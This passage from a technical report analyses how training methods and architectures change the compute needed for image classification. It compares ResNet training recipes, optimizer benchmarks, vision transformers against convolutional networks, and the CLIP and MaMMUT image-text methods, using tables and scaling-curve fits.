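*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) did much the same for ResNet-50, with training budgets tens of millions of times larger. It kept the 2015 network unchanged and introduced three training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which run for 600, 300 and 100 epochs. All three blend and distort the photographs more heavily than the old recipe and use a newer optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters). A3 also trains on images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which halves the arithmetic.

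The compute totals below assume 4.1 billion multiply-adds per full-size image and count two FLOP for each.

| Recipe | Epochs | FLOP | Top-1 accuracy | Compute relative to row above | Compute factor per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old PyTorch recipe | 90 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 76.1% | – | – |
| A3 | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 78.1% | 0.57 | below 1 |
| A2 | 300 | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 79.8% | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| A1 | 600 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 80.4% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

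A3 gains two points of accuracy with 43% less compute, so its efficiency gain at the old accuracy is at least 1.8-fold. After that, each extra point roughly triples the compute. Each point requires an additional 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP between A3 and A2, and 1.6 × 10¹⁹ between A2 and A1. The last figure is the least certain, because accuracy varies by about 0.1 points between runs that differ only in their random starting values.

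A short run can get a good part of the benefit, but not with the same techniques as a long one. Stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, lowers A3's accuracy by half a point, makes almost no difference to A2, and raises A1's accuracy by 0.4 points. Testing it only in 100-epoch runs would have missed this gain. Wightman and colleagues left it out of A3 because of its effect on short runs, along with a technique that puts several altered copies of the same photograph into a batch. Both tend to slow early learning but improve the final result.

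### The same recipes on smaller and larger networks

Wightman and colleagues also applied their recipes unchanged to other networks. The next table shows the ResNets, assuming that the old recipe took 90 epochs for all of them.

| Network | Old recipe, FLOP | Old recipe, accuracy | A3, FLOP | A3, accuracy | A1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 69.8% | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ | 68.2% | 71.5% |
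| ResNet-34 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 73.3% | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 76.1% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 77.4% | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 78.3% | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 80.6% | 82.0% |

Training a larger network raises accuracy with less compute than training for longer. ResNet-152 trained with A3 slightly outperforms ResNet-50 trained with A1 and uses a quarter of the compute. Moving from ResNet-50 to the larger networks multiplies compute by about 1.5 per extra point of accuracy, compared with about 3 for lengthening the run. The 300- and 600-epoch recipes make sense mainly when the finished network has to stay small.

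Interpolating between the A3 results in the table gives a rough efficiency gain at several budgets. The new recipe needs 1.4 times less compute than the old one to match the old ResNet-18, 1.8 times less to match the old ResNet-50 and 4.6 times less to match the old ResNet-152. From the old ResNet-18 to the old ResNet-152, the gain more than triples while the old recipe's budget grows only 6.5-fold.

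This gain depends on scale, but it is weak evidence about much larger runs. Wightman and colleagues tuned the new recipe for ResNet-50, so it may suit the smallest networks badly. The old recipe also seems to be nearing the lowest error it can reach with 1.28 million images, which may inflate the gain, and a larger dataset would lower that limit.

Vision transformers depend even more on long training at these budgets. ViT-S, which is about the size of ResNet-50, trails it by 4.3 points with A3 and leads it by 0.2 with A1.

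### Training method or architecture

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of training methods and architecture separately for ResNet-200, a deeper member of the ResNet family. They started from 79.0% top-1 accuracy with the old 90-epoch recipe and added one change at a time. New training methods raised accuracy to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. Training methods account for 3.2 points of the 4.4-point gain, or almost three quarters.

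Those 3.2 points also took 3.9 times the compute, or about 1.5 times per point, because the new recipe lasts 350 epochs instead of 90. Without the other changes, the longer run lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network overfitted, memorising its training photographs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Bello and colleagues added the methods that counter overfitting only after lengthening the run, so their list can't show how much those methods would have helped in 90 epochs.

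The order of the changes matters in other ways too. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and a test of dropout alone would have shown only that loss. But then reducing weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Dropout and weight decay both restrain the network, and together they had restrained it too much.

The best architecture also depends on how long the network trains. In 10-epoch runs, Bello and colleagues got more from widening a network's layers than from adding layers. In 350-epoch runs, adding layers was clearly better, and at 100 epochs the better choice varied with image size. For this reason, they warn against choosing a design from small experiments.

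Wightman and colleagues show that the choice of training recipe can determine which of two networks performs better. ResNet-50 beats a vision transformer of similar size by 0.3 points with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but loses by 1.2 points with one tuned for the transformer. A percentage split between "training" and "architecture" is therefore specific to the networks and recipes in the experiment.

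Many of these methods may matter less when training images are plentiful. Bello and colleagues note that researchers who pre-train on 300 million images leave out many of these methods, because altering images helps most with small datasets or many epochs.

### Optimizers and fixed ImageNet targets

The AlgoPerf contest compares training algorithms by the time they take to reach a target accuracy, with the network, data and hardware held fixed. Its ImageNet targets are 77.4% top-1 accuracy for a ResNet-50 and 77.3% for a vision transformer. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 18 entries on eight tasks.

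Distributed Shampoo won among the entries that could try several settings per task. This optimizer accounts for how parameters interact instead of scaling each one separately. It cut training time by an average of 28% compared with well-tuned NAdamW, a standard optimizer, making training about 1.4 times as fast. On the vision transformer, it was 2.1 times as fast.

Shampoo had no measurable advantage on ResNet-50. Only one entry, Generalized Adam, reached the target reliably, and it needed 97% of the time limit. Shampoo and NAdamW each reached it at least once in five attempts, but fewer than the three times the rules required. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the organisers had set this target using settings that already suited such a well-studied network.

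*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round, in which each of 13 entries had to use one group of settings for nine tasks. None reached the ResNet-50 target. The organisers also calculated results for easier targets that allowed 10% more error. The table compares NAdamW with Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not use a planned decline in the learning rate. Times are given as shares of the time limit.

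| Network | Target accuracy | Schedule-Free AdamW | NAdamW | Speed-up over NAdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | not reached | not reached | – |
| Vision transformer | 75.0% | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Vision transformer | 77.3% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On the vision transformer, changing the accuracy target by 2.3 points turns an almost twofold lead into a loss. The learning-rate schedule is a likely reason, as in the 2020 study. When the learning rate is scheduled to decline over a run, much of the accuracy tends to come late, so a NAdamW run planned to end sooner might have reached 75% much earlier.

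Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of several optimizers and scored them by speed, partly by extrapolating unfinished runs. With the best settings for each task, Muon, an optimizer from 2024, scored 1.97 and NAdamW scored 1.51. With one group of settings for all tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW scored 0.99. Muon's advantage depends on searching for the best settings for each task, and the scores don't include the compute used for that search.

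### What the 184-fold fall in cost measured

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* required entrants to reach 93% top-5 accuracy. The $12.60 entry used to calculate the 184-fold fall in training cost appears on its leaderboard under September 2018, a year later than the date Hernandez and Brown give. In March 2020, a team at Alibaba Cloud lowered the cost to $7.43, bringing the total reduction to 313-fold. The organisers stopped taking entries that month.

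Hernandez and Brown write that such a figure combines better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. The leaderboard doesn't record operations, so the published results can't show how much each contributed to the 184. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) notes that some entries only ran the same operations faster, while others, such as those using less precise arithmetic, could need more training steps but run each one faster. An entry of the second kind may cost less to train even though it uses more operations.

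Faster training can cost more. The Alibaba team's $7.43 run used one machine. With sixteen machines, the same network and software finished in under three minutes but cost $14.42.

The five fastest and five cheapest entries all used ResNet-50, although several came after EfficientNet, which needs far fewer operations. Entrants might have preferred the older design because, as Bello and colleagues explain, EfficientNet's layers do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. At 84.0% accuracy, their improved ResNet trains 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNet-B6 on Google's chips, even though it uses 1.8 times as many FLOP per image.

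### ImageNet records and savings since 2019

OpenAI's public table still ends with EfficientNet in 2019. Its lowest training compute totals are 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy and, after correction, 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach ResNet-50's, counting each multiply-add as two FLOP. Lower totals may exist elsewhere. The newer ResNet recipes can't extend the series at AlexNet's level, because their published results give accuracy at the end of training but not the epoch at which each network passed 79.1% top-5 accuracy.

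At ResNet-50's level, the old recipe takes 7.6 times as much compute as EfficientNet-b1, while A3 takes about 4 times as much and reaches a higher accuracy. By this rough comparison, better training of the 2015 network removes about 30% of EfficientNet's lead, measured on a logarithmic scale.

*AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train sparse networks, in which most connections are switched off. An earlier method periodically switches all the connections back on to find out which ones to keep. The new method reactivates only a promising few, and matches the earlier one on ImageNet with fewer theoretical operations. Both methods produce sparse networks, so the comparison doesn't measure any gain over ordinary training.

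Henry and colleagues compare their method with ordinary training. They train two half-width networks separately, place them side by side inside a full-width one with the connections between them set to zero, and train the result. The half-width networks can also start from quarter-width ones. For DeiT-Base, a vision transformer whose standard 300-epoch training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the method saves 30% of the compute at similar accuracy, even counting the compute for all the smaller networks. Both the method and the ordinary training also learn from a trained teacher network, which the compute formula leaves out, so the saving on the whole process would be somewhat smaller. At lower accuracies, which take shorter runs, the saving reaches 42%. The efficiency gain thus falls from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.4 as the runs get longer.

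## Convolutional networks and vision transformers as budgets grow

All the networks behind the 44-fold gain are convolutional. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) made the largest change to image classifiers since then by replacing convolutions with the attention layers used in language models. When both are trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this vision transformer needs far more training compute than a ResNet to reach the same accuracy. With 300 million images, it needs about half as much.

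### What a convolution builds in

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the image, often three by three pixels, and applies the same filter at every position. This design assumes that nearby pixels are informative together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner can therefore detect one in the bottom right without training on any there.

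A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Some of its layers apply the same operation to every patch, but its attention layers update each patch using information from every other patch, however far away. Each patch also has a position code, but at the start of training these codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn that from the photographs.

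Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the vision transformer learns the two-dimensional layout of images during training. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position embeddings, which also reflected the image's rows and columns. Some attention heads in the early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolution does. Hand-designed two-dimensional embeddings did not improve accuracy, but removing position embeddings altogether lowered it by almost three percentage points.

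This suggests that the ranking should reverse as the training set grows. The convolutional network has an advantage when photographs are few because it doesn't need to learn the geometry of images from them. With many photographs, that advantage shrinks, and the assumption about nearby pixels may become a handicap, since information from distant parts of the image has to pass through several layers before the network can combine it.

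### The reversal with more photographs

The next table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for networks pre-trained on three collections and then trained further on ImageNet. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge networks, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

| Pre-training photographs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet-1k) | 73.4% | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
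| 14 million (full ImageNet) | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| 303 million (private Google collection) | 80.7% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

On the smallest collection, the large transformer does worse than the base one, and ResNets beat both. The transformers overtake the ResNets on the two larger collections. But the rows differ in training length as well as data. Counting repeats, the networks were trained on about 400 million images in the first row and at least two billion in the last.

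The transformer's deficit on ImageNet-1k is large when measured in compute. Training ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while ResNet-152 reaches 78.3% accuracy with 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP using the old 90-epoch recipe. The transformer's efficiency gain relative to ResNet-152 is therefore no more than 0.2, even though it had an extra round of training on larger images.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test on random subsets of the Google collection. They kept the settings fixed and recorded each network's best accuracy during training. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, was much less accurate than ResNet-50 with 9 million photographs but more accurate with 90 million or more. A larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152, showed the same reversal.

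A later experiment suggests that the length of training can matter more than the number of different pictures. Li, Xie and Cubuk (*Scaling (Down) CLIP*, 2024) trained five image networks with similar compute requirements using CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures to their captions. When they showed every network each picture once, ResNet-50 was best at low compute and ViT-B/32 overtook it as the number of pictures grew. But when they fixed the number of training steps and varied only the number of different pictures, ViT-B/32 was best at every size. Captions describe more of a picture than class labels do, which may make a small collection harder to memorise.

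Li and colleagues found the crossover at about 400 million images, both in image retrieval and on tests with few labelled examples. For ViT-B/32, that is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, excluding the text network. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports that CLIP and a newer image-text method, MaMMUT, also switch rank between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

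### With data plentiful, a steady twofold gain

To compare the designs by compute, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids on the full Google collection, mostly for 7 epochs and sometimes for 14. They used the same optimizer and batch size for all of them. The transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets with the same average performance on five test datasets.

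Their published results are also enough to calculate the gain on ImageNet at several budgets. The transformer's compute figures in this table are interpolated between neighbouring networks.

| ResNet | ResNet's compute (FLOP) | Top-1 accuracy | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 80.7% | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 81.9% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 |
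| ResNet-152, double width, 7 epochs | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 85.0% | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 |
| ResNet-152, double width, 14 epochs | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 85.6% | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 |
| ResNet-200, triple width, 14 epochs | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 87.2% | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.9 |

The gain hardly changes as the ResNet's training budget grows 34-fold, from about 200 to 6,000 times AlexNet's. This is the best evidence in vision for a gain that doesn't depend on scale, at least between 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and with plenty of data.

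The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the largest ResNet reached 93.5% with 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ViT-L/16 reached the same accuracy with 7.8 × 10²⁰, about a quarter as much. But on ImageNet with cleaned-up labels, the double-width ResNet-152 scored 89.7% with 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while ViT-L/16 scored 89.4% with 7.8 × 10²⁰. The transformers have no consistent advantage on the cleaned-up labels, so part of their twofold gain on the original labels may come from learning those labels' quirks.

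The same paper also reports a much larger but less reliable difference. ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% with 680 TPUv3 core-days, whereas the large ResNet BiT-L took 9,900, almost 15 times as many, to reach 87.5%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the training schedule, optimizer and other settings also affect such comparisons, and their controlled study suggests that the architecture accounts for only a small part of the difference.

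### Hybrids and a gain that shrinks

In the hybrids, a ResNet-50 processes the image first and a transformer works on its output, so the early layers have the convolutional assumptions built in. The table again uses interpolation to compare the hybrids with pure transformers of the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Hybrid's compute (FLOP) | Top-1 accuracy | Pure transformer's compute (FLOP) | Hybrid's efficiency gain |
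|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 84.9% | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 85.7% | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 |
| 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 86.6% | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| 1.7 × 10²¹ | 87.1% | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.9 |

The hybrid's gain over the pure transformer clearly depends on scale, and a 16-fold increase in compute removes it. This somewhat surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who thought convolutions might help a transformer of any size. The trend can't continue for long. If it held over another thousandfold increase, the hybrid would need 15 times as much compute as the pure transformer, which is implausible because the hybrid is mostly a transformer. The gain more likely settles near 1, where both need about the same compute.

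Whether the efficiency gain over convolutional networks shrinks as budgets grow also depends on the new method. The pure transformer's gain over ResNets stays at about 2, while the hybrid's falls from 5.2 at its smallest budget to 1.9 at its largest.

In *ViTamin*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that hybrids always lose their advantage. They trained networks on captioned pictures and tested them on ImageNet without further training. With 1.28 billion pictures, the medium-sized hybrid CoAtNet-2 beat a transformer of the same class by 2.9 points and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, by 3.2. Going from medium to large added 6.3 points for the transformer, 4.9 for ConvNeXt and only 2.8 for the hybrid, which would put the large hybrid slightly behind the large transformer. But the large hybrid used so much memory that they had to halve its batch size.

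Chen and colleagues then designed a hybrid with only a few convolutional layers at the start. Its large version beat a large transformer by 2.0 points with the same data and training scheme, so the earlier hybrids' advantage may have faded because of their particular design. They matched networks by number of parameters, not by compute, so these results don't measure an efficiency gain.

### A stronger convolutional baseline

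The ResNets in these comparisons use the 2015 design, with some changes to normalization. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argue that many papers on vision transformers chose weak baselines like these. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that ResNets reach similar accuracy to transformers when trained with modern procedures.

Smith and colleagues instead used NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021 without batch normalization. They pre-trained a series of NFNets on about four billion labelled Google images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPUv4 core-hours, and then trained them further on ImageNet. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. The loss on held-out images from the pre-training collection followed a straight line against compute on logarithmic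 scales, as it does for language models.

The table compares the largest NFNet with published results for three Google transformers. Smith and colleagues estimated the TPUv4 figures for the transformers by running the original code on that chip.

| Network | Type | Top-1 accuracy | TPUv4 core-hours | TPUv3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% to 90.4% | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) |
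| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) | over 500,000 |

The paper gives the NFNet's TPUv3 time as 250 core-hours, which must be a misprint for 250,000. The higher NFNet accuracy comes from including four altered copies of each photograph in a batch during fine-tuning on ImageNet.

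On the TPUv4, the NFNet needs slightly less time than SoViT for the same accuracy, a gain of about 1.2. On the TPUv3, it needs slightly more, and the gain is 0.9. NFNets are designed for the TPUv4 and run less well on other chips. Neither design has a large advantage in training time. The table can't show which needs fewer FLOP, because core-hours depend on both the number of operations and how fast the chip performs them.

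Training ViT-G/14 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, based on the operation counts and image totals that Zhai and colleagues give. If the NFNet's training had the same chip utilization, it took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 40,000 times AlexNet's budget. The comparison therefore extends to budgets well above that of the largest ResNet in the 2020 study.

The comparison is still rough. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' compute by eye from typical training speeds. They also used a newer and larger dataset than the one used to train the transformers, and restarts may have caused some runs to skip images. Small differences in accuracy also matter a great deal at this level. ViT-G/14 took 2.3 times as long to train as ViT-g/14 for an extra quarter of a point, so an error of 0.1 points in either network's score would change the measured gain by about 40%.

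Even so, the result is evidence against the belief that convolutional networks can't make good use of very large datasets. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so pre-training added several points. The result also suggests that much of the transformers' apparent lead came from comparing them with weak baselines. Their twofold gain over ResNets may reflect general progress between 2015 and 2021 more than the switch from convolution to attention.

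NFNets appeared at about the same time as vision transformers, so the result doesn't show how the methods of 2012 would perform at such budgets. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one with enough capacity and a training signal that stays stable as it passes through the layers. A much larger AlexNet might not qualify, since it has neither residual connections nor batch normalization, so the efficiency gap between it and a modern network could still grow with scale.

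### Other tasks

Which architecture is better also depends on the task. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pre-trained a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans, the largest such collection so far. They had first tested design choices at matched compute budgets. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and lesions, which depends on precise position. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and generating reports.

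Harsy and colleagues conclude that large-scale pre-training increases these differences instead of removing them. This is evidence against a general rule that built-in assumptions become less valuable as data grow. ImageNet classification requires only naming the main object, so the assumption about nearby pixels may become unnecessary unusually early on this task.

*Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares networks that predict how easily fluid flows through a porous material. It reports that convolutional networks learned faster and transformers needed much longer training. The comparison didn't match compute, but it fits the pattern that transformers do worse in short training runs.

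### A curve that flattens at both ends

Predicting the gain at larger budgets requires the shape of the scaling curves. For vision transformers, Zhai and colleagues fitted

$$\text{error} = a\,(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

where C is compute and c is the floor. The constant d matters only at tiny budgets, where even a network that always guesses the most common class gets some answers right. A pure power law would predict an error that rises without limit as compute goes to zero, and d prevents this. Between the two ends, the curve is close to a power law for over two orders of magnitude.

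Published results show the flattening. This table lists some of the best networks at widely spaced training budgets and their ImageNet error using ten labelled examples per class. The last column gives the exponent of the power law through each result and the one above it.

| Network | Compute (FLOP) | Error | Exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 60.4% | – |
| ViT-B/32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 43.6% | 0.16 |
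| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 27.6% | 0.18 |
| ViT-g/14 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 18.7% | 0.14 |
| ViT-G/14 | 5.9 × 10²² | 15.1% | 0.07 |

At 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, lowering the error by one percentage point takes about 1.3 times the compute. At the higher budget in the last row of the table, it takes at least 2.7 times. A new method that improves accuracy by one point at both budgets therefore appears to give twice the efficiency gain at the higher one. If a study finds such an increase, it might reflect little more than the error approaching its floor.

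Zhai and colleagues checked that the same kind of curve fits networks trained on 1 to 13 million public ImageNet photographs. They caution that their conclusions may not hold at larger scales or for other kinds of network. The measured gap between networks also depends on the test. The small transformer Ti/16 needed nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to match it in the test with ten examples per class, but only about 20 times as many when both had further training on all of ImageNet.

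### What uncertain exponents do to a forecast

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues estimated exponents for two ResNets, two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They pre-trained all six on the 300-million-image Google collection and tested them on ImageNet and three other datasets with 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. Within each family, the larger network had the steeper exponent on ImageNet. Neither ResNets nor transformers therefore have a single exponent, and comparing a small ResNet with a large transformer would confuse the effect of size with that of architecture.

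The fitting method also changes the exponents. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a formula that, in addition to having a floor, lets the curve flatten when performance is near random guessing. It gave steeper exponents than the usual formula with only a floor, and it gave the best predictions of longer training runs' results in over 70% of the image tests.

The exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 that fitted one transformer's curve almost equally well each came with a different floor. Two invented curves show how this is possible. Let x be the amount of training, and let the errors in percent be

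$$5 + 50\,x^{-0.24} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 17.5 + 37.5\,x^{-0.40}$$

Both curves start at 55% error when x = 1 and reach 27% when x = 30, and they stay within two points of each other in between. With another thousandfold increase in training, the first falls to 9% and the second only to 18%. The second curve has the steeper exponent, but its error is twice as high because its floor is higher.

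Even if both methods have the same floor, the range of exponents makes forecasts very uncertain. The formula for a varying gain implies that a thousandfold increase in the old method's budget multiplies the gain by 1000^(1 − α/β), where α is the old method's exponent and β is the new method's. The table shows this multiplier when either exponent could lie anywhere in the range.

| | New method: 0.24 | New method: 0.32 | New method: 0.40 |
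|---|---|---|---|
| **Old method: 0.24** | 1 | 5.6 | 16 |
| **Old method: 0.32** | 0.1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| **Old method: 0.40** | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1 |

A gain of 1.9 could become anything from 0.02 to 30. The corners of the table somewhat exaggerate this range, because fitting both curves the same way would probably push both exponents in the same direction. But a modest difference is enough to change the conclusion.

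In the 2020 comparison of ResNets and transformers, including or leaving out one small network changes which design is forecast to do better at a much larger budget. If one ignores the floor and draws a power law from ResNet-101 to the largest ResNet, the exponent is 0.117. From the smallest transformer to the largest, it is 0.110. The transformers' gain of 1.9 at 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP would then shrink to 1.3 at a budget a thousand times larger. If the ResNet line starts one network lower, at ResNet-50, its exponent is 0.135 and the gain would shrink to 0.4, which favours the ResNets.

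## Image-text models whose ranking reverses with compute

For ResNets and vision transformers, the forecast at much larger budgets depends on the curve fit. CLIP and MaMMUT, two ways of training on captioned pictures, are a clearer case because researchers have trained both above and below the budget at which their ranking reverses. CLIP is more accurate at smaller budgets and MaMMUT at larger ones.

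### Classifying without ImageNet labels

CLIP trains two networks together, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. For a batch of N captioned pictures, the training program compares every picture with every caption, which gives N² similarity scores. It adjusts both networks so that the N matching pairs score high and all other combinations score low.

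The two networks can then classify ImageNet photographs without having seen any ImageNet labels (zero-shot classification). Researchers put each of the 1,000 class names into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", and the text network turns each result into a list of numbers. The predicted class is the one whose list is most similar to the photograph's. *Generative Models* (2026) describes these lists as fixed classification weights that need no training data from the task.

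An image-text model has to learn the difference between two breeds of terrier from whatever people wrote next to their pictures, and the class name has to mean the same thing in a caption as it does in ImageNet. This takes far more compute than training on ImageNet labels. On the fitted curve below, CLIP needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match AlexNet's published top-1 accuracy of 63%, over 100 times the compute used to train AlexNet. But an image-text model can sort pictures into any classes one can name. Its zero-shot accuracy is also a good guide to what the image network has learned. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found in *DataComp* that zero-shot accuracy ranks models in almost the same order as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's output.

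### Where MaMMUT overtakes CLIP

MaMMUT adds a second training task to CLIP's matching of images and captions. Its text network processes each caption twice, once for the matching and once to predict the caption word by word using the image.

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues used both methods to train 15 vision transformers, combining five network sizes with three patch sizes. They used 11 amounts of training, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion captioned pictures, and tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run. For each compute budget, they kept the run with the lowest error, then fitted a curve to these runs.

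They put the crossing between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. It falls in this range on three open datasets of about 1.4 billion pairs each (DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN), for both ImageNet classification and finding the picture that matches a caption. It also stays there when the learning rate is constant instead of declining. The evidence from DFN is the weakest, because those runs stop at about 10²⁰ FLOP, just where the curves meet. But when Nezhurina and colleagues trained the networks further to outline objects in photographs, MaMMUT took the lead with less compute, at about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

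These totals cover only the forward pass. The 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP listed for CLIP's ViT-L/14, for example, is 168.6 billion FLOP per captioned picture times 3.07 billion pictures. Including the backward pass roughly triples the totals, which puts the crossing at 3 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute, or about 60 to 570 times AlexNet's budget and 2,500 to 25,000 times EfficientNet-b0's. All later budgets include the backward pass unless marked otherwise.

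### The gain at three budgets

The fitted curve has the same form as the one for vision transformers above:

$$\text{error} = A\,(C + B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

C is forward-pass compute in GFLOP (billions of FLOP), B flattens the curve at very small budgets, and E is the floor. For models trained on DataComp, the ImageNet parameters are as follows.

| | A | B (GFLOP) | α | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.862 | 9.7 × 10⁷ | 0.227 | 11.1% |
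| MaMMUT | 79.970 | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 0.233 | 7.6% |

(The paper prints B as 18.391 and 19.111, which must be natural logarithms. Read that way, both curves start at about 100% error with no training, as they should with 1,000 classes.)

At 10¹² GFLOP, the power-law part of CLIP's error is 57.862 × (10¹²)^(−0.227), or 10.9%, and the floor brings the total to 22.0%. MaMMUT's floor is 7.6%, so it reaches the same total when its power-law part is 22.0 − 7.6 = 14.4%, which takes 6.0 × 10¹¹ GFLOP. MaMMUT's efficiency gain over CLIP is therefore 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The table gives the gain at this budget and two others.

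| CLIP's training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy | MaMMUT's training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 58% | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7 |
| 3.0 × 10²¹ | 78% | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 7.8 × 10²¹ | 80% | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 2.2 |

At AlexNet's budget, the curves give accuracies of about 19% for CLIP and 12% for MaMMUT, and a gain of 0.5. A researcher limited to runs of that size would have concluded that MaMMUT doubles the compute requirement.

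Comparing the actual runs, without any curve, supports the upper part of the table. CLIP reached 78.4% with a ViT-H/14 and 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while MaMMUT reached the same accuracy with a ViT-L/14 and 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is a gain of 1.8. For CLIP's next smaller run, at 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, interpolating between MaMMUT's results gives a gain of 1.3.

### Why the gain grows

Part of the reason is that MaMMUT's relative overhead is smaller for larger networks. With the smallest network, its second pass through the text and its extra layers bring the arithmetic per captioned image to 2.5 times CLIP's. With ViT-L/14, the ratio is 1.2 because the image network accounts for most of the arithmetic. This drop in the ratio would by itself roughly double MaMMUT's gain between the smallest and largest budgets, which is about half of the rise from 0.5 to 2.2 on a logarithmic scale.

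In the fitted curves, the gain triples from the first row of the table to the last, mostly because MaMMUT has a lower floor than CLIP. The exponents are nearly equal and alone would raise the gain by only about 15%. If CLIP's budget grew to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain would be 9, and it would grow without limit as CLIP approached its floor of 11.1%.

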